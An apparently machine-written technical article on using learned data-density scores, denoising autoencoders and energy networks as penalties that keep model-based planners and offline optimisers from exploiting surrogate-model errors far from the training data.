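# Using learned data-density scores to keep optimised AI outputs near the training distribution

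## Why optimisers leave the training data

A density penalty is a term in an optimisation objective that lowers the score of candidates unlike a learned model's training data. Engineers add one when they use the model to search for a good candidate, such as a sequence of robot movements, a molecule or an image. Without the penalty, the search tends to end on candidates that get high scores from the model by mistake, and such mistakes are most common where training data were sparse. Researchers have tried using the penalty to keep searches near the training data in robot planning, reinforcement learning from fixed data sets and image generation.

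The learned model in such a search is a *surrogate* for a test that is slow, expensive or dangerous to run. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, give the examples of a carbon-capture material, a catalyst and a protein binder, where the real test is a laboratory experiment or a long physics calculation. A surrogate can score millions of candidates in the time that one real test takes, so the designer searches over the surrogate's inputs and sends only the candidate with the highest predicted performance to the laboratory. In the strictest version, offline optimisation, the designer has a fixed set of past results and cannot run new tests during the search. According to *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026), the best candidates may lie where the data are sparse, and searching for them leads into regions where the surrogate is unreliable.

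### The winner is usually overrated

Suppose that 1,000 candidates all have a true value of zero, and that the surrogate's prediction for each is off by a random error, normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation one. This surrogate is unbiased, so its prediction for a randomly picked candidate is right on average. But the optimiser takes the top-rated candidate, which here is the one with the largest error. Grossmann (2022), in *Distribution of the maximum of random variables*, calculates that the largest of 1,000 such errors averages 3.24. On average, the surrogate therefore predicts a gain of more than three standard deviations for a candidate that offers no real gain.

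Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, after a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their figures (an average overestimate of 0.85 standard deviations with three options and 1.54 with ten) and gives a short proof. Write $v_i$ for the true value of option $i$ and $\tilde v_i$ for its estimate. Let $i^*$ be the option with the highest estimate and $i'$ the one that is truly best. Then

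$$\tilde v_{i^*} - v_{i^*} \;\ge\; \tilde v_{i^*} - v_{i'} \;\ge\; \tilde v_{i'} - v_{i'}.$$

The first step holds because $i'$ has the highest true value, and the second because $i^*$ has the highest estimate. With unbiased estimates, the last quantity averages zero, so the first quantity, the disappointment, averages zero or more.

Expected disappointment is greatest when the options' true values are equal. With three options, it falls from 0.85 to 0.22 if their true values are one standard deviation apart, because the best option then usually has the highest estimate. Errors that the options share also cause less disappointment, since they raise or lower all the estimates together.

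If errors are equally large everywhere, searching more candidates makes the overrating only slightly worse. Ma and Zhao prove that, for errors with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the highest-scoring of $N$ candidates is overrated by at most $2\sigma\sqrt{\ln N}$ on average, where $\sigma$ is the size of a typical error. Going from a thousand candidates to a million raises that bound by only about 40%.

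A surrogate's errors are larger in some regions than in others. Suppose 990 of the same 1,000 candidates lie close to the training data, with errors of standard deviation 0.1, and the other ten lie far away, with errors of standard deviation 1. The largest error among the 990 averages about 0.32, and the largest among the ten averages 1.54. The winner comes from the distant ten about 99 times in 100, although they make up only 1% of the candidates. The optimiser selects for large positive errors, which are mostly far from the data, so it ends up there even if nothing in its objective rewards novelty.

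A surrogate's good average score over all candidates is weak evidence that it is accurate on the one the search will choose. Ma and Zhao show that a surrogate can explain arbitrarily close to all of the variance in true values and still rank the worst candidate first.

### Planning through a learned model

In robotics the usual form of this search is *trajectory optimisation*. A dynamics model $f$, learned from past experience, predicts the next state of the robot and its surroundings from the current state and action: $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$. The planner feeds each prediction back into the model with the next action, and so unrolls the model over a whole sequence of actions up to some horizon $H$. It adds up the predicted rewards,

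$$G(a_t, \dots, a_{t+H}) = \sum_{\tau=t}^{t+H} r(s_\tau, a_\tau),$$

and then adjusts the actions to make $G$ larger. Here the surrogate is the whole unrolled chain, and its input is the whole sequence. Six joint torques over 30 steps already make 180 numbers to adjust, and each prediction inherits the errors of the ones before it.

A gradient-based planner computes the derivative of $G$ with respect to every action by backpropagating through the chain, then moves all the actions slightly in the direction that increases $G$. A common choice for this is Adam, the standard algorithm for training neural networks. A gradient-free planner only compares the predicted results of candidate plans. The best known is the cross-entropy method (CEM), which *Bilinear World Models* (2026) describes in detail. CEM draws a batch of samples from a normal distribution over action sequences, runs each through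 the model, refits the mean and variance to the best few, and repeats. *Regularizing Model-Based Planning with Energy-Based Models* (Boney, Kannala and Ilin, 2019) lists practical advantages of treating the model as a black box in this way: the samples can run in parallel, and there are no derivatives to pass back through a long chain, where they can explode, vanish or become chaotic.

With either kind of search, engineers rarely execute the full plan. Under *model predictive control* (MPC), the robot carries out the first action or first few, observes where it has ended up, and plans again. Replanning corrects errors before they accumulate, but the planner can still exploit the model, and replanning can make this more likely. Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* that each new search continues from the last solution,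 so the planner in effect optimises for longer per action.

The same paper describes planning as "an adversarial attack against the agent's own forward model". In an ordinary adversarial attack, someone alters an image's pixels until a classifier gives the label they want. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) optimised a mosaic of coloured blocks until an image classifier labelled it a tabby cat with probability 0.99. A planner adjusts actions instead of pixels, and it raises predicted reward instead of a label's probability. The attack is an unintended by-product of searching hard, and a more efficient optimiser makes it more effective. Boney and colleagues suggest that this may be why planners had made little use of gradients, which work well for training the models.

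*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gives an early example, in which an agent was trained entirely inside a learned imitation of a video game where monsters throw fireballs. In initial experiments the agent found a way of moving that made half-formed fireballs vanish, which the real game does not allow. The gap between the agent's performance in the imitation and in the real game depended on how much randomness the imitation contained. With almost none, the agent survived 2,086 time steps out of a possible 2,100 in the imitation but only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than an agent acting at random (210). With much more randomness, it survived 918 steps in the imitation and 1,092 in the real game. The vanishing fireballs are a better example of a search finding an error than the low-randomness scores, because with almost no randomness the imitated monsters never fired whatever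 the agent did, so surviving took no skill.

Ha and Schmidhuber used a gradient-free optimiser, so exploitation does not require gradients, but gradients may make it worse. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) compared a model's predicted distance to the goal with the distance the plan achieved in a simulator. On a maze task, the gap grew steadily under gradient-based planning and stayed close to zero under CEM, a gradient-free method. One explanation they offer is that small uphill steps carry a plan smoothly out of the training distribution. Another is that ordinary training does not ensure that a network's gradients are well behaved, a weakness that *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) likens to the brittleness of image classifiers.

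CEM's good results on the maze do not carry over to every task. Tian and colleagues executed CEM's plan after every round of search on a task called Wall, in which an agent must pass through a door between two rooms. Success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. On the maze task that Agrawal and colleagues had used, with the same family of model, CEM still solved every problem it had solved in earlier rounds, which is consistent with their result. How much damage CEM does therefore depends heavily on the task and on the model's faults. In seven of thirteen combinations of model, task and gradient-free planner, the final plans failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems that an earlier round had solved.

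Making the model more accurate does not necessarily solve this problem. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies (rules for choosing actions) in the opposite of their true order. For the set of all policies, including those that change their behaviour over time, the paper proves that any model whose ranking differs from the true one strictly reverses at least one pair, except in trivial cases. The reversal may do little harm, and a given search may not find it. But a model cannot be assumed safe to optimise without limit just because its errors are small.

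### Charging for unfamiliarity

If the large errors lie far from the data, an obvious remedy is to make distance from the data expensive. In its general form the optimiser maximises

$$G(x) + \alpha \log p(x),$$

where $x$ is the candidate (for a planner, the predicted states together with the actions), $p(x)$ is the probability density that the training data assign to it, and $\alpha$ is a weight that the designer sets. The logarithm makes the price depend on ratios. A plan in a region one tenth as dense as another's must offer about $2.3\alpha$ more predicted reward to win. With $\alpha$ at zero the search has no protection, and with $\alpha$ very large it returns the most typical-looking thing it can find, more or less regardless of reward. The idea was not new in 2019. A referee, in the reports that NeurIPS published on the paper (2019), noted that engineers in optimal control already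 penalised unreliable trajectories with density estimates fitted to past experience. The novelty in Boney and colleagues was to use a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to remove noise from data, in place of an explicit estimate of $p(x)$.

The scheme rests on the assumption that the surrogate's error grows as the training data become sparser. This is plausible because training constrains a network only where there are examples, but the assumption can still fail in two directions.

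The surrogate may be wrong in the midst of its data. When Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall, they found that the stored positions in the training set disagreed with the video frames about how far each action moved the agent. The model had learned both versions. Correcting the positions and retraining raised CEM's success from 39% to 82%, whereas confining the actions to the range seen in training raised it only to 52%. On another task, in which a robot arm moves a cube, only 3% of the planned actions left that range, and the final plan still failed 16% of the problems that an earlier one had solved. (A range limit is a much cruder tool than a density, of course. A sequence can be very improbable although every action in it is ordinary.)

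The surrogate can also be right about an unfamiliar candidate, in which case the penalty discards a real improvement. This is a serious drawback if the best candidates are rare in the data. Familiar candidates are not necessarily safe, either. The same referee objected that the penalty concerns the reliability of the model's predictions and does not prevent a machine from entering a state in which it will break.

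The main alternative is an *ensemble*, a set of models trained on the same data from different random starting points. The models tend to agree where the data constrain them and diverge elsewhere, so their disagreement $u(s,a)$ can serve as the penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the general form as $r(s,a) - \lambda u(s,a)$, where $\lambda$ is the weight, and lists MOPO and MOReL as methods of this type. Unlike density, which depends only on the data, disagreement reflects what the surrogate has failed to learn. However, training several models takes more compute, and the method needs a sound estimate of uncertainty. According to *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026), inaccurate estimates often degrade performance. On Wall, penalising the disagreement of five predictors raised CEM from 39% to 61%. Tian and colleagues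 reached 76% by using a small network to infer the actions from the predicted states and penalising plans whose actions did not match.

Pessimistic value estimates are a second alternative. According to *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), conservative Q-learning lowers the estimated long-run value of actions that the data do not support. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021) similarly trains the surrogate not to overestimate unfamiliar inputs near the data.

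Whether a density penalty is a good choice among these depends first on whether the optimiser can fool it too. In practice, $p(x)$ or its gradient comes from another learned network with errors of its own, which the optimiser can exploit as it searches the sum of the objective and the penalty. Boney and colleagues raised this problem and argued that a denoiser avoids it because it learns the gradient of the log density directly. A test by Tian and colleagues gives some reason for doubt. On problems that CEM had already solved, they used the distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example to try to tell later plans that failed from those that still worked. This did no better than chance, because the search had already pushed every prediction towards a realistic arrival at the goal. The test measured distance rather than density, and only at the end of each plan, so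 the question remains open for denoisers.

The other question is whether the penalty can still distinguish good actions from bad ones when the number of possible actions is vast. The simulated robots in the 2019 experiments had between one and eight controls. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly $10^{470}$ texts of 100 tokens, and almost every sensible one is absent from any training set, so novelty alone cannot identify the bad texts. A useful penalty would have to be smaller for a sound new answer than for a string of words that merely exploits the surrogate.

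## Log density, its gradient, and what a denoiser learns

To maximise $G(x) + \alpha \log p(x)$, a planner needs the density of the training data around a candidate, or at least the direction in which that density increases. The data set is a finite list of points and contains neither, so a model has to estimate one of them. A denoiser estimates the direction without computing the density.

### Density, score and the normalising constant

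A probability density $p(x)$ is a function whose integral over any region equals the probability that a data point falls there. Its integral over the whole space is therefore one. The value at a single point depends on the units of measurement and can exceed one, so only the ratios between points carry meaning. The score is the gradient of the log density:

$$s(x) = \nabla_x \log p(x) = \frac{\nabla_x p(x)}{p(x)}.$$

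The score has one component for each coordinate of $x$, giving the rate at which the log density rises as that coordinate increases. For a one-dimensional normal distribution with mean zero and variance $v$, the log density is $-x^2/(2v)$ plus a constant, and the score is $-x/v$. The score points back towards the mean, and its magnitude grows with distance from the mean.

A neural network could output a log density directly if it were not for the requirement that the density integrate to one. Suppose that the network outputs an arbitrary number $E(x)$, its *energy*, which is low for likely points. The corresponding density is

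$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \int e^{-E(z)}\,dz.$$

The normalising constant $Z$ is a sum or integral over every possible $x$. Greyscale images of only 64 by 64 pixels have about $10^{9{,}860}$ possibilities (Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli, 2025, *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*). *Energy-based models for inverse imaging problems* (Habring, Holler and colleagues, 2025) describes the integral as numerically infeasible at the sizes that occur in imaging.

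The penalty does not need $Z$, because $\alpha \log Z$ is the same for every candidate. The standard training method, maximum likelihood, needs $Z$ because it raises the model's density at the training points, and without $Z$ the network could do that by lowering its energy everywhere. But $Z$ does not depend on $x$, so it drops out of the gradient of the log density, which is $s(x) = -\nabla E(x)$. In 2005 Aapo Hyvärinen used this fact to fit models by matching scores instead of densities. His objective contains second derivatives of the energy, which take a lot of computation for a large network, but training on noisy data avoids both $Z$ and these derivatives.

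### Why the best denoiser contains the score

Take a data point $x$ and add Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every coordinate, giving $y = x + \sigma\varepsilon$. The noisy points have a density of their own, a smoothed version of $p$:

$$p_\sigma(y) = \int p(x)\, N(y; x, \sigma^2 I)\,dx,$$

where $N(y; x, \sigma^2 I)$ is the normal density centred on $x$. The denoiser $g$ receives $y$ and tries to return $x$, and training minimises the average of $\|g(y) - x\|^2$.

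Many different originals could have produced the same $y$. Write $m(y)$ for their average, weighted by how probable each one is given $y$. The expected loss at that $y$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|g(y) - x\|^2 \,\big|\, y\big] = \|g(y) - m(y)\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[\|x - m(y)\|^2 \,\big|\, y\big].$$

The second part does not depend on $g$, so the best denoiser returns the average original, $g^*(y) = m(y)$.

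The next step is to differentiate the smoothed density. The derivative of the normal density with respect to $y$ is the density itself times $(x-y)/\sigma^2$, and so

$$\nabla p_\sigma(y) = \int p(x)\, N(y; x, \sigma^2 I)\, \frac{x - y}{\sigma^2}\,dx.$$

Now divide both sides by $p_\sigma(y)$. The left side becomes the score of the smoothed density. On the right, $p(x)N(y;x,\sigma^2 I)/p_\sigma(y)$ is, by Bayes' rule, the probability density of the original $x$ given $y$. The integral is therefore the average of $(x-y)/\sigma^2$ over the possible originals:

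$$\nabla \log p_\sigma(y) = \frac{m(y) - y}{\sigma^2}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad g^*(y) = y + \sigma^2\, \nabla \log p_\sigma(y).$$

The best denoiser corrects a noisy point by adding $\sigma^2$ times the score at that point. Training the denoiser doesn't require knowing $p$ or $Z$.

Statisticians know this as Tweedie's formula. In their paper on energy-based models, Boney and colleagues trace it to work by Robbins on other kinds of noise, Miyasawa's 1961 result for Gaussian noise in one variable, and Raphan and Simoncelli's extension to many variables. The formula relies on the noise being Gaussian, because the derivative of the log noise density is then linear in $x$ and the score depends on the possible originals only through their average. In *Energy-Tweedie*, Leban (2025) works out what happens with other noise. Under Laplace noise, which has heavier tails, the score averages the directions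 from $y$ to the possible originals but ignores their distances, so it points roughly towards their median. A denoiser trained on such noise with squared error would still return the mean, so its correction would no longer be proportional to the score.

A single Gaussian gives an easy check. If the data have mean zero and variance $v$, the noisy data have variance $v + \sigma^2$ and score $-y/(v+\sigma^2)$. The formula then gives

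$$g^*(y) = y - \frac{\sigma^2 y}{v + \sigma^2} = \frac{v}{v+\sigma^2}\,y,$$

which is the textbook rule for shrinking a noisy measurement towards the mean. With $v = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the denoiser multiplies its input by 0.8 and moves a point at 2 to 1.6. Dividing the correction of $-0.4$ by $\sigma^2 = 0.25$ gives $-1.6$, the smoothed score at that point. The score of the original, unsmoothed data there is $-2$.

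That gap closes as the noise shrinks. Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, proved that the best denoiser's correction, divided by $\sigma^2$, tends to the score of the unsmoothed data as $\sigma$ goes to zero. The limit is pointwise, so how small $\sigma$ must be may differ from one point to the next. In their work on robot planning, Boney and colleagues treated the smoothed and unsmoothed scores as approximately equal and suggested that the smoothed one may behave better in practice.

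### What the training covers

A network can also learn the score directly. The loss is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left\| s_\theta(y) - \frac{x - y}{\sigma^2} \right\|^2,$$

where $s_\theta$ is the network's output. Each target $(x-y)/\sigma^2$ is just the added noise, reversed and rescaled. A single target is a poor guide to the score at $y$, but the derivation above shows that the targets for a given $y$ average to exactly $\nabla \log p_\sigma(y)$, and a network trained with squared error learns the average. Vincent (2011), in *A Connection Between Score Matching and Denoising Autoencoders*, established this equivalence, and the method now goes by the name of *denoising score matching*. Setting $g(y) = y + \sigma^2 s_\theta(y)$ turns the loss into the ordinary denoising loss divided by $\sigma^4$, so training a denoiser and training a score network are the same task.

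With a finite training set $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the density of the noisy samples is a sum of $n$ Gaussian bumps, one centred on each example, known as a Parzen estimate. The denoiser with the lowest training loss returns a weighted average of the training examples, with weights proportional to $\exp(-\|y - x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2)$. If $\sigma$ is small, nearly all the weight goes to the nearest example, and the score points straight at it. The log of this smoothed density is closely related to the distance to the data. A useful denoiser therefore needs either enough smoothing or a network that generalises between the examples instead of fitting them perfectly.

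The noise level therefore limits how much detail the learned density can have. Two tight clusters less than $2\sigma$ apart merge into a single peak, and the smoothed density is then highest halfway between them, where there may be no data. With less noise the clusters stay separate, but training covers less of the space around them. In Alain and Bengio's experiment with data along a spiral, a denoiser trained with too little noise worked close to the spiral, but its corrections elsewhere were erratic, and some led to a stable point well away from any data. An optimiser following those corrections could settle there. Training with more noise typically removed such false attractors.

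One way to choose $\sigma$ is to pick the value whose Parzen estimate gives held-out data the highest likelihood. Saremi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2018) did this in *Deep Energy Estimator Networks* and got 0.14 for images of handwritten digits. The best value falls as the data set grows, but the number of examples needed to bring it near zero rises exponentially with the number of dimensions. Some smoothing is therefore unavoidable for complex data.

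The loss is an average over noisy training points, so a large error in the score adds almost nothing to it where such points rarely fall. In $d$ dimensions, a noisy copy lies about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ from its original. For a plan of 180 numbers and $\sigma = 0.1$, that distance is about 1.3, and very few copies land much closer or further away. A candidate 10 units from all the data is far outside the training range, so the denoiser's output there is extrapolation, as is the surrogate's prediction. Even clean examples can be unusual inputs. Boney and colleagues gave their denoiser plans without added noise, and where data vary in only a few of their many directions, almost no noisy training input looks as clean as the original data.

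There is a further problem with the output itself. The true score is the gradient of a function, which requires that

$$\frac{\partial s_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{\partial s_j}{\partial x_i}$$

for every pair of coordinates. An ordinary network with $d$ outputs need not satisfy this. Suppose that in two dimensions the true score is $(-x_1, -x_2)$ and the network has learned $(-x_1 - c x_2,\; -x_2 + c x_1)$, which adds a slight swirl. A planner that followed this field once around a circle of radius 1 would appear to gain $2\pi c$ in log density and would end where it started. No function of position can behave like that, so the field does not define a log density at all.

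How much the swirl matters depends on the use. In two-dimensional tests, Saremi and colleagues found that networks trained to output the score directly had a swirl far from zero. Alain and Bengio could have ruled it out by forcing the two layers of their denoiser to share weights, but they got much better results without the constraint and concluded that one should not worry too much about it. Guth and colleagues cite later work on image denoising in which the swirl contributed little to the error. These judgements are about average denoising quality near the data. The swirl is a greater risk for a search that takes many steps or needs to compare two distant candidates, because small inconsistencies accumulate along the path.

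### Log density, score and denoising error as penalties

A trained denoiser invites three different penalties, and papers do not always keep them apart. One is the log density itself, a number that an optimiser can compare between any two candidates. Another uses the score as a gradient: the planner adds $\alpha s(x)$ to the gradient of its predicted reward and moves accordingly. If the score is exact, this gives the same steps as climbing $G(x) + \alpha \log p_\sigma(x)$, but it supplies no value for a gradient-free optimiser to compare. The remaining option is to subtract a multiple of the denoising error. By the formula for the best denoiser,

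$$\|g^*(x) - x\|^2 = \sigma^4\, \|\nabla \log p_\sigma(x)\|^2.$$

The denoising error is proportional to the squared length of the score, so it measures how steep the log density is at $x$. A density penalty should instead increase as the log density gets lower. Where the log density is low but flat, the denoising error is small even though the penalty should be large.

Consider a smoothed density with two equal peaks of unit variance, at $-4$ and $+4$:

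$$p_\sigma(x) \propto e^{-(x-4)^2/2} + e^{-(x+4)^2/2}, \qquad s(x) = -x + 4\tanh(4x).$$

The density at $x = 0$ is about 1,490 times lower than at a peak, but the score and the denoising error are both zero there by symmetry. For several points, the following table gives the score, the denoising error, and the log density relative to its value at a peak.

| $x$ | Log density relative to a peak | Score | Denoising error, in units of $\sigma^4$ |
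|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7.31 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −6.76 | 3.03 | 9.2 |
| 0.52 | −6.05 | 3.36 | 11.3 |
| 2 | −2.00 | 2.00 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.50 | −1.00 | 1.0 |

Under a log-density penalty, a candidate at 0 would need $7.31\alpha$ more predicted reward to score as well as one at a peak, but the denoising error gives it no penalty. The error is even lower at 0 than at 5, so 0 counts as more familiar, although the density at 5 is about 900 times higher.

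The two penalties can also push in opposite directions. At $x = 0.3$ the score is $+3.03$, so a planner following it moves right, towards the peak at 4. A planner reducing the denoising error moves left, because the error falls from 9.2 to zero on the way to 0. Between 0 and 4, the score is largest at $x \approx 0.52$, where its derivative, $-1 + 16/\cosh^2(4x)$, is zero. From any point closer to 0 than this, minimising the denoising error moves the candidate to 0, where the density between the peaks is lowest. This problem can remain in higher dimensions. If the data form a single Gaussian in every other coordinate, the error gains a term for each of them, and the midpoint is still a local minimum.

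Differentiating the penalty shows the cause. Let $H(x)$ be the matrix of second derivatives of $\log p_\sigma$. Then

$$-\nabla \|g^*(x) - x\|^2 = -2\sigma^4 H(x)\, s(x).$$

Near a peak, the log density curves downwards in every direction, so $H$ is negative and the step leads broadly uphill, as it should. In a valley between two peaks, the log density curves upwards along the line joining them, so the step along that line points downhill.

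In Alain and Bengio's spiral experiment, the trained denoiser's corrections shrank almost to nothing halfway between neighbouring arms, because corrections on either side of the midline pointed to different arms. Reconstruction error was therefore low in a region of low density, which is a direct counterexample to earlier researchers' use of low error as a sign of high density. However, Alain and Bengio say that they trained the network several times and displayed two of the best-looking results.

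Boney and colleagues derived their planning penalty from the score but used the denoising error, $\|g(x) - x\|^2$. If the program treats the denoiser's output $g(x)$ as a constant when differentiating this error (known as stopping the gradient), the result is proportional to $g(x) - x$, and hence to the score. They reported that stopping the gradient brought no benefit in their experiments, so they let it pass through the denoiser. The choice does not arise with a gradient-free planner such as CEM, which only compares values of the denoising error. In their later paper on energy-based models, Boney and colleagues acknowledged that using the denoising error this way was inaccurate, since it does not correspond to energy.

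The example suggests why the inaccuracy may do little harm in some tasks. A planner that starts close to past experience is on the slope of a density peak, where using the log density, the score or the denoising error as a guide moves it back towards the data. The three guides give different results when the search crosses between separate clusters of data, as it might if a robot's records contained two different gaits.

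Even when the density has a single peak, the denoising error weights directions differently. For a Gaussian with smoothed variances $v_i$, moving one standard deviation from the mean along any axis lowers the log density by one half, but the denoising error is $\sigma^4/v_i$. If one variance is ten times smaller than another, an equally improbable move produces ten times as much error along the narrower axis. Penalising this error would push a planner strongly to preserve tight relations in the data, but only weakly to constrain quantities that vary freely. That may be desirable, but it differs from using $\alpha \log p(x)$, which penalises equally improbable moves equally.

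All these figures assume a perfect denoiser. In the two-peak example, only about one noisy sample in 4,100 falls within 0.52 of the midpoint, so a real network might learn the valley poorly and its correction might reach zero somewhere else. If the network is continuous, its correction must still be zero somewhere between the peaks, because it points left near one peak and right near the other.

### Networks that learn the energy

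One remedy is to make the network output a single number and obtain the score by differentiation. Saremi and colleagues call their version a *deep energy estimator network*, or DEEN. It outputs an energy $E_\theta(y)$, and training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left\| x - y + \sigma^2\, \nabla_y E_\theta(y) \right\|^2.$$

This is the denoising loss again, with $-\nabla E_\theta$ in place of the score. A perfectly trained network would have an energy equal to $-\log p_\sigma$ plus an unknown constant, and the constant does not matter for a penalty. The score is now a gradient by construction, so the swirl cannot occur, and a gradient-free optimiser can compare candidates by their energy. In the two-peak example, an accurate energy would be 7.31 higher at the midpoint than at the peaks. Training takes more computation, because each step has to differentiate the network once with respect to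 its input and again with respect to its weights.

On patches of natural photographs, a DEEN reduced the squared error per pixel from 0.0308 to 0.0106 in a single denoising step, compared with 0.0174 for a conventional filter. In their second paper, Boney and colleagues trained a DEEN and a denoising autoencoder on 1,000 samples from a one-dimensional mixture of Gaussians. Both estimated the score reasonably well, but the DEEN's curves were smoother, and only the DEEN also gave an energy. They then used the DEEN's energy as a penalty in robot planning, where it did somewhat better than the denoising error.

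An energy network still learns only from slopes, and only where there are noisy data. This makes the relative densities of two separate clusters hard to learn. Suppose the left peak in the example held 90% of the data instead of half. The true log density at the left peak would then exceed that at the right by $\log 9 \approx 2.2$, but the score near the peaks would hardly change. The score would change noticeably only in the valley, where its zero would shift from 0 to about 0.29, and the network has very few training samples there. It can therefore fit the slopes around both peaks almost perfectly and still get their relative heights wrong.

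Guth and colleagues demonstrate the failure in 1,000 dimensions, using a mixture of two Gaussians with the same centre and different widths. Nearly all its samples lie close to one of two spheres, with almost none in between. A model trained by ordinary denoising score matching learned the score accurately only where the data lay, and its energy was wrong even after they adjusted the constant.

### Comparing densities across noise levels

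Their solution is to train one energy network on many noise levels. Strong noise widens the clusters until they merge, so noisy samples fill the gap and the clusters' relative heights become easy to learn. That information must then carry over to low noise levels, where the clusters separate. An ordinary denoising loss does not ensure this, because it treats each noise level separately and leaves a different unknown constant in the energy at each one.

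Guth and colleagues therefore add a second loss for the way the energy changes with the noise. Let $t = \sigma^2$ be the noise variance and $U(y,t)$ the exact energy, $-\log p_\sigma(y)$. Repeating the derivation of the denoiser formula, but differentiating with respect to $t$ instead of $y$, gives

$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial t}(y,t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{d}{2t} - \frac{\|y - x\|^2}{2t^2} \,\middle|\, y\right].$$

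Noise of variance $t$ moves a point by an average squared distance of $td$. If the likely originals of $y$ are closer to it than that, the right side is positive, and the density at $y$ falls as the noise grows. The quantity inside the brackets is easy to compute from a clean image and its noisy version, so it can serve as a regression target, like $(x-y)/\sigma^2$. Training minimises a weighted sum of the two losses, a method called *dual score matching*.

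The second loss also makes it possible to find the normalising constant. At the largest noise level, the noisy data are almost exactly Gaussian, and the average energy of a $d$-dimensional Gaussian with variance $t_{\max}$ is $\frac{d}{2}\log(2\pi e\, t_{\max})$. After training, Guth and colleagues add a constant to the network's energy so that its average matches this value. Total probability stays at one as the noise changes, so the same constant applies at every noise level, including zero. On the 1,000-dimensional mixture, this method recovered the correct energies.

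An ordinary diffusion model learns scores at many noise levels, and computing an image's density from them is slow because it requires an integral over all those levels. The new network needs only one evaluation per image. It takes about twice as long to train as a plain score network, and it denoises slightly better at all but the lowest noise levels. To test reliability, Guth and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. With 100,000 training images each, the two networks gave almost the same log density to any given image. This shows that the estimates depend little on which images the network was trained on, though Guth and colleagues note that both networks could share the same bias.

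The remaining discrepancy was about 0.1 decibels per pixel, around 1% of the typical difference between images. Summed over 4,096 pixels, it amounts to a factor of $10^{41}$ in density, or about 94 units of log density. A designer who sets $\alpha$ according to the typical differences between images can probably ignore that. But it is too large an error for judging whether one kind of image is ten times as common as another, since a factor of ten is a difference of only 2.3 in log density.

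Zilberstein, Segarra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems*, extend the method to noise that differs in strength between pixels or between spatial frequencies. A matrix $\Sigma$ of noise variances and covariances replaces the single variance $t$, and the second loss matches the derivative of the energy with respect to that whole matrix. One trained network then gives comparable densities for many kinds of damage to an image. In one test, strong noise covered a central square of unknown size, and the researchers recovered the size of the square and the strength of the noise by choosing the values that made the damaged image most probable. A network trained without the second loss failed this test, which is good evidence that the second loss makes energies comparable across noise conditions.

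With an explicit density, a sampler can also reject proposed moves based on the ratio of the densities before and after each move. Samplers that use only the score propose small random moves and accept them all. When Zilberstein and colleagues filled in missing parts of faces, eight corrective steps with rejection slightly reduced a measure of perceptual error, from 0.093 to 0.089, while steps without rejection left it at 0.093. The method takes more computation to train than a score network, and it handles only noise that is independent between pixels or between frequencies.

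With these advances, log densities take less computation to evaluate and are easier to compare, but mainly for inputs that resemble noisy training data. Both losses average over such inputs and do not constrain the energy elsewhere. Guth and colleagues offer no guarantee that a low training loss means an accurate energy, and they warn that out-of-distribution detection may be unreliable. They regard this as a limitation of all current score-based and unnormalised energy-based methods.

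## Denoising autoencoders as a penalty in robot planning

Boney and colleagues used the simplest form of denoiser for their planning penalty, with a single noise level and no explicit energy. They applied it to a few steps of the plan at a time, because a density over long vectors is very hard to learn. In their first experiment, a whole plan contains 3,900 numbers, counting both actions and predicted measurements, while five consecutive steps contain 65.

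### Scoring a plan window by window

Let $o_\tau$ be the observation at step $\tau$, meaning whatever the sensors measure, and $a_\tau$ the action. A window of the plan is $x_\tau = (o_\tau, a_\tau, \dots, o_{\tau+w}, a_{\tau+w})$, and the planner maximises

$$G_{\text{reg}} = G + \alpha \sum_{\tau} \log p(x_\tau),$$

where $G$ is the predicted reward and $p$ is the density of such windows in past experience. The windows overlap, so most steps count more than once and the sum is not the log density of the whole plan. Suppose that each step depends only on the one before it and that each window holds two steps. The sum then equals the log density of the whole plan plus the separate log densities of all its steps except the first and last. The planner therefore pays extra for steps that are unusual in themselves, and it pays nothing for an oddity that shows only over a stretch longer than a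 window.

A gradient-based planner needs the derivative of this objective with respect to each action $a_i$. Write $J_{\tau i}$ for the matrix of derivatives of the window $x_\tau$ with respect to $a_i$. The denoiser's correction stands in for the score, with the factor $1/\sigma^2$ absorbed into $\alpha$:

$$\nabla_{a_i} G_{\text{reg}} = \nabla_{a_i} G + \alpha \sum_{\tau} J_{\tau i}^{\top}\, \big(g(x_\tau) - x_\tau\big).$$

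The planner cannot move a predicted observation directly. The correction $g(x_\tau) - x_\tau$ gives the direction in which the window would look more familiar, and $J_{\tau i}$ converts that direction into a change of action. Because the model carries the effect of every action forward, the sum includes all later windows. (The formula in the paper stops $w$ steps after the action, but software that differentiates the whole chain picks up the rest.)

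In their experiments, Boney and colleagues used the simpler denoising error as the penalty. For each window, they subtracted $\alpha\|g(x_\tau) - x_\tau\|^2$ from the predicted reward.

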